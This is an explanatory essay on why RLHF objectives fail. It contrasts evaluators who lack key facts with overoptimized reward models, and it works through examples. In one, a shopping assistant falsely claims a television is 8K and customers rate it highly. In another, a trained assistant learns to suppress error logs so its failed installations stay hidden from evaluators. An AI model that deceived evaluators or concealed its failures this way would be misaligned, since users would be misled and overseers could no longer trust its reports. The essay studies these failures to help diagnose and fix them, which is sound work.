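# Missing Information or an Overoptimized Proxy: Diagnosing Why an AI Objective Fails

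## Why helpfulness is hard to specify, and two explanations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful. People compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the system towards answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and many later chatbots have used it too. Sometimes the resulting system scores well but serves its users badly.

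*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example involving a shopping assistant. A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution and has three sets to choose from. The assistant can see a product record that the customer cannot. The record lists option A as an 8K set at $1,860 and option C as an 8K set at $1,438. Option B is listed at $1,010 with "resolution not specified". The assistant recommends option B as the most affordable set with 8K resolution. The customer buys it and gives the 8K resolution as the reason.

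Liang and colleagues scored buying nothing as 0 and buying something that lacked the required feature as −1. A purchase that met the requirement earned the lowest price that would have met it, divided by the price the customer paid. Option C would have earned 1 and option A about 0.77. Over the whole test set, this assistant's customers averaged −0.51, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing. But their average satisfaction with the service was 0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1.

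A language model simulated these customers, so caution is reasonable. But Liang and colleagues checked the simulation against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each, and the model's preference between two shops matched the human majority every time.

The customers gave their ratings at the end of the conversation, but most of what makes shopping advice good or bad happens after that. Liang and colleagues argue more generally that helpfulness depends on the consequences of what the user goes on to do, so nobody can judge it from the answer alone. In the television case, the record already showed that the assistant had no basis for its statement, but the customer had no way to see it. In other cases, the decisive fact does not exist yet when the user gives the rating. A student who asks which course to take may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

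*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the same difficulty with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training example, so they settle for whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. The *target* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can observe it. The *evaluator* is the person or model whose judgements supply the training signal. A *proxy* is anything that training optimizes in place of the target.

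### From comparisons to a trained system

RLHF starts from a language model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask evaluators which they prefer. When a question has no correct answer, evaluators find it easier to compare answers than to grade each one on an absolute scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

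To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and the chance that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A an even chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

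The *reward model* is a language model with an extra output that produces this score for any prompt and answer. Developers fit it by minimizing −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over the comparisons, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The formula has no term for what the evaluator knew, so if customers reliably prefer the reply that promises a cheap 8K television, a reward model that scores that reply higher has fitted its data correctly.

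The last stage optimizes the system against the reward model. For each prompt the system produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this can carry the system a long way from the sensible language model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new system ‖ starting system)

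KL divergence measures how far the new system's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over answers the new system produces, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. A larger penalty weight β keeps the system closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase reward. Researchers have tried many other restraints, but according to Lambert this one is still the most popular in 2026.

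A simpler way to use a reward model involves no further training. In *best-of-N* selection the system writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the top one. The KL divergence of this procedure has an exact formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used to plot their results:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

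The KL divergence is about 0.6 with 4 candidates, 6 with 1,000, and 10 with 60,000. Both N and KL divergence therefore serve as measures of *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard a procedure pushes towards a high proxy score. They work well for comparisons within one method but badly for comparisons between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL of 10 represents a different amount of optimization pressure in each.

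This outline simplifies real training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes developers repeating the stages with new comparisons and updated reward models. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers. Some methods also skip the separate reward model. One of them, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the system directly on the comparisons, and a system trained this way produced the television recommendation above.

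### Two explanations

Under the missing-information explanation, the fault lies in the evaluator's judgement. The evaluator could not see the facts that determine whether the answer helped, and approved an answer they would have rejected if they had seen the product record. Training worked correctly on the judgements it was given. Even a reward model that predicted those judgements perfectly would have rewarded the false claim.

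In the other explanation, the evaluator's judgement is sound but the learned score is wrong. A reward model sees a limited set of answers in training and must extrapolate to the rest. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a system optimized hard enough against it will produce answers longer than any evaluator would choose. This is *overoptimization*, which means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it lower the target. It can happen even when the reward model fits the comparisons well. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats how a reward model behaves under optimization as a separate question from how well it fits the preference data.

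Gao and colleagues made this distinction in a short passage on the limits of their work. They had studied the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but they noted that their experiment could not capture another mismatch, between the labels and what people intend. This can happen when labellers choose options that only appear to match their intent. They gave the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They called both mismatches sources of overoptimization, which is reasonable, since in both cases a proxy goes up while the target goes down. But this means that readers cannot tell from the word alone which mismatch someone has found.

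Missing information is the natural explanation for the television example, because the customer visibly lacked the deciding fact. The failure also appeared under DPO, which has no separate reward model to go wrong. This is some evidence for missing information, but it is limited because DPO still fits an implicit reward to the comparisons, and Lambert notes that methods of this kind can also overoptimize. Liang and colleagues also trained a version with an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning, and it did worse, with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71. The extra loss could come partly from the reward model, or simply from optimizing harder for the same mistaken judgements. The averages cannot separate these two causes. Doing so requires scoring the same answers with the reward model, with the evaluator, and with the evaluator again after they learn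 the facts.

### Goodhart's law and the 2016 list of causes

Writers on both explanations appeal to Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers start using it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For RLHF, the idea is that high scores correlate with good answers among ordinary outputs, but the correlation weakens once training selects outputs for their scores.

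*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also favors cases where noise raised the score. In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. In the *causal* variant, someone changes the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. The standard example is the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

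The differences have consequences for reward models. Gao and colleagues worked through a regressional case in which the target and the noise are independent and normally distributed. The share of any gain in the proxy that reaches the target is then

Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy is a real gain in the target, so the target never falls, however hard one optimizes. In their experiments the target did eventually fall, which means something besides simple noise was involved. They expected the extremal variant to be the main cause.

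Manheim and Garrabrant treat incomplete knowledge as the reason anyone has to use a proxy at all, and none of their four variants of Goodhart's law is about an evaluator who lacks facts. This is why the law makes a poor diagnosis. Liang and colleagues call their customers' misplaced satisfaction a Goodhart dynamic, and Gao and colleagues say the same of a reward model that extrapolates badly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a single "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy reward, which covers both. This is a sensible way to survey a large field, but it adds together errors that enter at different stages, so nobody can tell from the total which stage to repair.

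Lambert calls overoptimization fundamental and unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead treats divergence between proxy and target as something to measure case by case, since the target can improve, stall or get worse as the proxy rises. The survey's position seems more useful for diagnosis. Even if every learned reward fails under enough optimization pressure, a particular system may never have reached that point, and its failure would then need another explanation.

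The idea that an objective can fail from separate causes is older than RLHF for chatbots. Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of *reward hacking*, their term for a system finding an easy way to maximize its formal objective that violates the designer's intent. Their list has separate entries for "Partially Observed Goals" and "Goodhart's Law". In the example for partially observed goals, a robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. In the example for Goodhart's Law, designers notice that successful cleaning correlates with bleach use and reward the robot for using bleach, so it pours bleach down the drain.

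The match with the two explanations is only partial, though. In "Partially Observed Goals", the robot sees imperfectly, and the designers write a flawed reward because the robot has no perfect measure of its own success. In the television case, the assistant could read the record but the evaluator could not. The uninformed evaluator is closer to the paper's discussion of "scalable oversight", where thorough human evaluation takes too many resources to use often. There, a robot that hides a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real state of the room. The overoptimized reward model also matches a second entry on the list, "Abstract Rewards", which warns that a learned reward function may have pathologically high values somewhere, which a system can then find. The argument for having a list still applies in full. Amodei and colleagues thought it more fruitful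 to trace bad objectives to general causes than to blame each one on a careless designer.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Suppose a company finds that its assistant keeps recommending televisions based on features nobody has confirmed. If the evaluators lacked the facts, the company needs better-informed judgements. It could show evaluators the product record or collect ratings after the television arrives. Liang and colleagues had some success with simulating that later outcome. Buying ten times as many ratings from the same uninformed customers wouldn't help and might do harm, because the reward model would learn to reproduce their mistake more exactly.

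If the evaluators would have rejected these answers as they stood, paying for the product record won't fix the problem. The company can either make the score fit the evaluators better, for instance by collecting new comparisons on the system's current answers, or optimize the existing score less strongly, with fewer candidates in best-of-N or a larger β.

In practice, a company often has to guess which explanation applies. Lambert lists familiar symptoms of overdone RLHF, such as hedging, repetition and pandering to the user, and says it is still an open research question which training errors produce them. Trying a remedy does not always settle the question either, because optimizing less can limit the damage in both cases. A system that has moved less towards high scores has also moved less towards whatever misled the evaluators.

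## Measuring the failure as separate gaps

Separating the causes requires scoring the same answer in several ways. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines three rewards for a single output. The oracle reward measures what the developers want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the rating an ordinary evaluator gives in the few minutes available. The training reward is the automatic score that the system optimizes, usually from a reward model.

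Errors pass from the human reward to the training reward. If a confident tone misleads evaluators, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and training then produces more of it. Human ratings can therefore rise with the training reward while correctness stays flat. Wen and colleagues found this pattern with real evaluators.

The difference between the human reward and the oracle reward still mixes several problems. Wen and colleagues mention overload, bias and shortcuts, and an evaluator who never saw the product record would widen the difference too. A fourth measurement helps to separate these: the rating that the same evaluator would give after learning the relevant facts. The amount by which the learned score overstates the target then splits into three parts:

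learned score − target value = (learned score − rating) + (rating − informed rating) + (informed rating − target value)

The *model gap* is the learned score minus the evaluator's rating. The *information gap* is the evaluator's rating minus the informed rating. The *judgement gap* is the informed rating minus the target value, and it remains even when the evaluator has all the facts. The three gaps add up to the learned score minus the target value, both for each output and on average over all of a system's outputs. This is true by definition, but it shows which measurement to take before choosing a repair.

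*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes a similar division. It lists three reasons why a person may be unable to report the value of what an AI system did. The person may not see all of it. They may see everything but lack the competence to judge it, as with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Or they may recognize every relevant feature but be unable to say how much each one matters to them. Only the first reason produces an information gap. Someone who reads a whole proof and wrongly accepts it has a judgement gap.

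The boundary is a little arbitrary, because "an expert found an error on page 3" is also a fact one could give the reader. The division works best if "relevant facts" means evidence, such as a product record or a later outcome, and excludes other people's verdicts.

All four numbers also have to be on the same scale. For example, subtracting Liang and colleagues' average utility from their average satisfaction would be misleading because satisfaction with a service is not an estimate of utility. A reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant, which cancels out when we compare two systems on the same prompts. The units still need matching, for instance by fitting the scores to evaluators' ratings of ordinary answers.

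In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of what a system does, and they measure overestimation and underestimation separately. The average gap between how good the behaviour looks and how good it is equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, so the average gap can be zero even when there are large errors in both directions.

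### A worked example

Suppose customers ask an assistant about products, and the feature they need is present in 40% of cases. The assistant can check for the feature, but the customers who rate the answers cannot. Claiming that the feature is present is worth 1 if true and −1 if false. A hedged answer, such as "the listing doesn't confirm this", is worth 0.2.

The feature is present in 40 of every 100 cases. The starting system claims it in all 40 and in 10 of the 60 where it is absent, and hedges in the other 50. Its claims are right 80% of the time, so an evaluator who knows this track record but can't check individual cases rates each claim at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 and each hedge at 0.2. The average rating and the average value are both 0.40.

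Now compare two systems that training might produce, with evaluators who keep rating claims at 0.6.

| System | True claims per 100 cases | False claims per 100 cases | Average value | Average rating | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always claims the feature | 40 | 60 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Claims it only when true | 40 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −0.16 |

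The best system gets the worst rating because it replaced ten false claims with hedges. The evaluator sees only that ten answers went from an apparent value of 0.6 to a value of 0.2. Training on these ratings would favour the system that always claims the feature.

So far the learned score has matched the rating exactly. Suppose instead that the reward model overrates emphasis, scoring emphatic claims at 0.9 when evaluators would still rate them at 0.6. A system that always makes emphatic claims then has a learned score of 0.9 and a value of −0.2. The overstatement of 1.1 splits into a model gap of 0.3 and an information gap of 0.8. Correcting the reward model would remove the model gap, but the system's value would still be negative.

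The judgement gap is zero here because informed customers value each answer at exactly what it is worth. If informed customers were more forgiving and rated a false claim at −0.5, customers' uninformed rating of a claim would be 0.7 and their informed rating would average 0.1. The same total of 1.1 would then divide into a model gap of 0.2, an information gap of 0.6 and a judgement gap of 0.3. Asking customers more questions could not reveal the judgement gap. Finding it requires an *anchor*, meaning a measurement of quality from outside the set of evaluators.

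### Sources of error and optimization pressure

Best-of-N selection shows the effect of pressure in this example. Suppose that in each case without the feature, every candidate answer has an independent one-in-six chance of being a false claim, the same rate as the starting system. Suppose also that the score equals the evaluator's rating, so the model gap is always zero. A claim outscores a hedge, so the user receives a false claim whenever at least one of the N candidates is a false claim.

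With a single candidate, the rating and value are both 0.40. With 4 candidates, the rating rises to 0.48 and the value falls to 0.15, and with 16, they reach 0.59 and −0.16. A rising proxy with a falling target is the usual sign of an overoptimized reward model, but this reward model reproduces the evaluator's ratings perfectly.

The two explanations in the previous section are therefore different in kind. Missing information is a source of error, while optimization pressure enlarges errors from any source, including missing facts, poor judgement and a badly fitted reward model. A missing fact is better compared with a reward model's mistake, and how hard we optimized is a separate question to ask about both.

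Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a theorem that makes this more general. They wrote it to study how often a system agrees with users' false beliefs, but it applies to any bounded quantity g that one can measure on an answer, including each of the three gaps. For a given prompt, let r be the learned score and β the weight on the KL penalty. If training reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the average of g changes by

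change in average g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

The covariance and the average are computed over the starting system's answers. A gap therefore grows if answers with a larger gap tend to have higher exponentiated scores. A smaller β puts more weight on the highest scores. In the cases without the feature, false claims have an information gap of 1.6 and a learned score of 0.6, while hedges have a gap of zero and a score of 0.2. This makes the covariance positive, so optimization enlarges the gap.

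Shapira and colleagues conclude that pressure amplifies a bias without creating it, and that the bias must come from the learned reward. Overoptimization can still seem to create errors, because a reward model can look accurate on the starting system's answers and fail badly later. The reward model would already have given the wrong score to a rambling ten-page answer, but the starting system produced such answers too rarely for them to affect the average. In the feature example, the errors were also present from the start. The evaluator underrated each of the 40 true claims by 0.4 and overrated each of the 10 false ones by 1.6, so the errors cancelled exactly until selection changed the proportions.

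A small gap at the start is therefore weak evidence of safety under more pressure. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect can even reverse direction as pressure rises, because a few rare answers with extreme scores come to dominate the average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares a system aligned to the true reward with one aligned to a proxy, and finds that the proxy's effect grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The damage can still level off in practice. In the feature example, the value never falls below −0.20, because a system can't claim the feature more than 100% of the time.

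A hidden fact does most harm when the system can change how likely that fact is, given what the evaluator sees. The evaluator learned that claims are right 80% of the time, and the system that always claims the feature lowered that to 40% without changing how a claim looks. A fact the system doesn't influence, such as whether the courier will damage the parcel, does less harm. If damage is equally likely whatever the assistant writes, not knowing about it makes individual ratings wrong, but the damage lowers every system's value by the same amount. The rating errors add noise to training without favoring the worse system.

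### An evaluator who knows the system

If the problem comes from an outdated belief about what claims mean, an evaluator who kept that belief up to date should do better. Lang and colleagues prove this for an extreme case, in which the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves in every situation, knows how the environment works, and updates on each observation as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. In that case, the system's apparent value, averaged over its behaviour, equals its true value.

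The proof uses the fact that correct beliefs average out to the truth. If we replace each state the system produces with the ideal evaluator's beliefs after seeing the observation, then average over all observations, we get the original distribution of states, so the expected value is unchanged. In the feature example, an evaluator who knows that a system always claims the feature rates each claim at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is what the system is worth. The same evaluator rates the honest system's claims at 1, so the honest system's average rating rises from 0.36 to the correct 0.52. This evaluator wouldn't need to read the answers, since knowing the system is enough to work out its average value.

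Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and nothing else in their paper depends on them. Nobody can list what a language model would do in every situation, and someone who could would have little need to rate samples. Training also changes the system continually, while a reward model stores ratings of older versions. The correct rating for a claim is 0.6 for the starting system and −0.2 for the system that always makes a claim, and a reward model whose only input is the answer can't give both scores.

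Ratings that are right on average can still move training in the wrong direction. Suppose evaluators always know the current reliability of claims but still rate one answer at a time. As long as claims are right more than 60% of the time, a claim is rated higher than a hedge, so training keeps adding false claims until there are about 27 per 100 cases. The system's rating and value are then both 0.20, half the starting system's value. To steer training towards honesty, the evaluator would have to compare whole systems and see that a value of 0.52 is better than 0.40.

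In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator's beliefs don't adjust to the system at all. Lang and colleagues' main theorems cover this case, in which training rewards behaviour for how good it looks.

### The older version in economics

Economists studied a similar problem long before RLHF. In a *principal-agent* problem, a principal (such as an employer) wants an agent (such as a worker) to act on its behalf, but it can't observe everything the agent does, so it can only reward what it can measure.

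Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an extra measurement is worth having. The principal sees a result x, which depends on the agent's effort a and on luck, and could also pay according to a second signal y. Let f be the probability density of x and y given the effort. The signal is worthless exactly when this density factors as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Under this condition, anyone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from y. If the condition fails, some contract that uses y makes both parties better off, however noisy y is. One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose machine breaks down. Learning that the fault was in a part outside the repairman's control allows fairer pay, and so better incentives at lower cost.

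The rule fits the television example well because the product record is informative about whether the assistant had grounds for its claim. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) adds that pay should depend on information that arrives late if that information is valuable. Ratings collected after the television arrives are an example.

Even within economics, the theorem assumes that the signal is free and that the contract can use it in any way. If the contract must take a simple form, such as a fixed price per unit, an informative signal may not help. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* (Dye and Sridharan, 2005) studies an agent who must both work on a project and report honestly when it is finished. It finds that whether a measurement belongs in the contract depends on the severity of the control problem as well as on how informative the measurement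 is.

A larger difference is that Holmström's principal knows the agent's preferences and can predict how hard the agent will work under any contract. This principal is much closer to Lang and colleagues' ideal evaluator than to a customer buying a television. Nothing fools the principal on average, and the loss arises because paying for results makes a cautious agent bear risk. The theorem therefore supports adding informative evidence in general, but it proves nothing about evaluators with false beliefs.

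Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, treat the strength of incentives. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so a teacher paid for scores may take time from the unmeasured work. If the test has no random error, their formula for the best rate of pay per unit of measured performance reduces to

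α = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the tested skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the untested ones. The C terms describe how the teacher's effort costs interact, and their ratio is how much untested effort each extra unit of tested effort displaces. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and each extra hour on the test displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best rate is 0.5. If each extra hour displaces a full hour, the best rate is zero.

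Holmström and Milgrom also give conditions under which a fixed wage is best even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. One condition is that the unmeasured task is essential, so that neglecting it ruins the whole job. Another is that the agent will do some work without any incentive. They point out that this willingness matters little in models with one task but can be decisive in models with several. The analogue in RLHF is that the starting system gives fairly good answers before any optimization. In the feature example, leaving that system alone yields 0.40, while fully optimizing it against the ratings yields −0.20.

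The distinction between source and pressure has a counterpart in economics. The Nobel lecture describes an agent who can raise measured output either by useful work or by manipulation, so stronger incentives waste more money on manipulation. The poor measure is the source of the error and the rate of pay sets the pressure, so either a better measure or a lower rate can help.

### Testing the analogy on reward models

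Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model directly to AI training. According to *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already used the more general principal-agent framework in 2020 to study AI systems whose rewards leave out some of what people want.

In Wang and Huang's model, an answer has N separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides limited effort among all N. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, and the designer's true goals drive the rest. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts too little effort into the qualities outside the evaluation, and they conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of any finite evaluation.

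For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort budget is 1. An even split is best and gives a total value of 1.41. If the evaluation covers only one quality, at its true weight, and λ is 0.5, the system spends 0.8 on that quality and 0.2 on the other, which lowers the total value to 1.34.

The conclusion is broader than the proof, however. Suppose the system receives a single score equal to the sum of both qualities. This counts as a finite evaluation by Wang and Huang's own axiom, because one number stands for two qualities, but maximizing it gives the best split. They reply that a single overall score leaves most directions in quality space uncontrolled. A system with a limited budget doesn't need to control each direction separately, though, if the score weights every quality correctly. Their proof assumes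 that the evaluation omits some qualities entirely, which is a common problem but doesn't follow from using a single score.

The same gap affects their argument about AI agents that use many tools. They reason that the number of interactions between tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools (ten tools make 45 pairs), so a budget for evaluating them one by one won't keep up. But a reliable check on the final outcome can cover many interactions without listing them, so the argument applies most strongly where no such check exists.

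The model also can't show how much to weaken incentives. At λ = 0 the system already follows the designer's true goals perfectly, so ignoring the evaluation has no downside. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, weaker incentives usually mean less useful work, and the best rate of pay balances that loss against the distortion. Developers using RLHF face the same trade-off when they choose β, because the starting system is not yet as helpful as they want.

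Wang and Huang's evaluator has no beliefs, which is the most serious omission for diagnosing missing information. Their evaluation either covers a quality or ignores it, so their theorem predicts that an assistant will neglect the qualities it ignores. A television assistant that behaved this way would put little effort into checking the resolution, but Liang and colleagues' assistant earned its high rating by making a false claim.

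## What failure from missing information looks like

Ratings can be wrong for several reasons at once, so Lang and colleagues isolate the effect of missing information with a mathematical model that removes every other source of error. Their evaluator compares two pieces of work using the Bradley-Terry formula, and would value both correctly if they could see everything that happened. Their reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and reproduces the evaluator's choices exactly. The judgement gap and the model gap are therefore both zero, and any remaining error is an information gap. Real evaluators are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the mathematical model.

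### How appearances become the objective

Let s be everything that happens while a system does a task, and let G(s) be the true value of s. The evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file. In the simplest case, s determines the observation, which we write as O(s). But different events can produce the same observation, so the evaluator has to guess which occurred.

B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to events s after seeing observation o. The *belief matrix* B collects these probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible course of events. Weighting the true values by the probabilities in a row gives the value that the evaluator expects after seeing that log. Every course of events that produces the log gets this same apparent value:

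G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The true objective, J, is the average of G over whatever the system does. RLHF instead maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs, because the evaluator's choices depend only on differences in apparent value. With enough comparisons, the choice frequencies determine those differences exactly, so the reward model learns G_obs up to a constant. Lang and colleagues show that the same argument covers DPO, the method used to train the television assistant.

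The evaluator's beliefs can be anything, including quite sensible guesses, but they don't adjust to the system as an ideal evaluator's would.

### Hidden errors and excessive logs

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards) with normal logging, or try with error messages suppressed. Normal logging records both success and failure. With error messages suppressed, the log still shows a successful installation, but after a failed one it looks as if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA.

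On a scale where stopping is worth 0, a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. If the installation works half the time, trying openly is worth 2.5 on average and trying with suppression is worth 2.0.

Suppose that an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. Such a log looks worth −3, better than the −5 of a visible failure. Trying with suppression therefore looks worth 3.5, and training selects it. From then on, every such log hides a failure, but the evaluator still puts the chance at 50%.

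To prevent this, the evaluator would have to suspect a hidden failure more than 83% of the time. In general, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, so evaluators who penalize hiding more heavily don't need to suspect it as often.

Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop, and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. Stopping leaves a silent log, which looks like a cover-up and which the evaluator values at −5.4. Trying openly averages −3.5, so training selects an installation attempt that will probably fail. No level of suspicion makes the assistant stop, because it hides its errors below 83% and tries openly above 83%.

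The second example involves installing Python and then NumPy, a Python library. This time normal logging records only errors, so a quiet success looks the same as not trying. A verbose option also records successes, but the long log annoys the evaluator. Relative to stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with a verbose log 4, and a failure −1. If half of the attempts succeed, the best choice is normal logging, worth 2.0 on average, but training never selects it. If the evaluator thinks a silent log has less than a 30% chance of meaning success, the assistant installs NumPy with verbose logging. If the evaluator thinks the chance is higher, the assistant stops after Python, because the evaluator may take the silent log for a success.

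| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Behaviour that training selects | Apparent value | True value | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppresses errors | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Installs nothing | 4.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Logs everything | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

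In two of these four failures, only the behaviour that training rejected has an information gap. When the evaluator was 90% suspicious, stopping looked worth −5.4 but was worth 0. A developer who measured the gap only on the finished system's outputs would find nothing wrong.

Lang and colleagues also simulated these examples, fitting reward models to a synthetic evaluator's choices. In the CUDA example, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted, and in the NumPy example, all but four parameter settings matched the prediction. These results confirm the derivation, but they don't show what real evaluators believe when they see a silent log.

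Evaluators can't always solve the problem by voting strategically. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best of three options occasionally fails visibly, while a worse option always looks the way the best one does when it succeeds. If evaluators favour that appearance, training picks the worse option because it looks that way more often than the best one does. If they vote against it, training picks the third option, which always looks like a failure.

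### Why one of two failures must occur

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing the system that training selects with a truly optimal one. In *deceptive inflation*, evaluators overestimate the selected system more, on average, than the optimal one, and the selected system looks better. In *overjustification*, evaluators underestimate the selected system less, on average, than the optimal one, and the selected system is actually worse. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could summarize last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would inform the advisor better but waste time better spent on next steps.

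Their Theorem 4.5 shows that at least one of these failures must occur under two assumptions. The first is that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same events always look the same. The second is that the system that looks best isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal system doesn't look best.

The selected system has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal one, so the gap between apparent and true value is larger. This gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. Higher overestimation combined with the higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, while lower underestimation combined with the lower true value is overjustification.

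Determinism matters earlier, when the reward model recovers G_obs from the evaluator's choices. If the same events could randomly produce different logs, each choice frequency would average over several possible logs. Because the Bradley-Terry curve isn't a straight line, converting that average back wouldn't give the average apparent value.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and the names suggest more than those definitions require. The assistant that installs nothing counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, although it justifies nothing, because it never produces a quiet success for the evaluator to undervalue and so underestimation falls to zero. "Deceptive" doesn't imply intent either.

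A large information gap also doesn't prove that training led to a bad choice. Lang and colleagues describe an option that evaluators overrate because it looks the same as a better but riskier one. The overrated option is still the right choice, because the riskier one usually fails.

Another of their examples qualifies the previous section's point that a hidden fact does less harm when the system can't influence it. Some episodes begin with bad luck that the system can't prevent. A detour would earn extra value but reveal the bad start to the evaluator, so training teaches the system to skip the detour. Facts outside the system's control can therefore still distort training if the system controls whether the evaluator finds out about them.

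### When knowing the evaluator's beliefs isn't enough

Lang and Forré point out that ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator as if they had seen everything. An obvious improvement is to model what the evaluator believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes what even a perfect model of those beliefs leaves open. A candidate target G̃ predicts exactly the same choices as the true target G when

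G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the target that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. The operator Γ adds up the rewards for each step of a task into a total, so its image, im Γ, contains every set of totals that step-by-step rewards can produce. The ambiguity consists of the changes that are in both ker B and im Γ.

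This can be serious. In the product-feature example from the previous section, the evaluator can't tell true claims from false ones and believes that 80% are true.

| | True claim | False claim | Expected value of a claim | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Target 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A person with target 1 and a person with target 2 would make the same choices between claims and hedges, however many comparisons we collected. But the best system under target 2 always claims the feature, which is worth −0.20 under target 1. In a one-step task like this, any assignment of values is possible, so im Γ rules nothing out.

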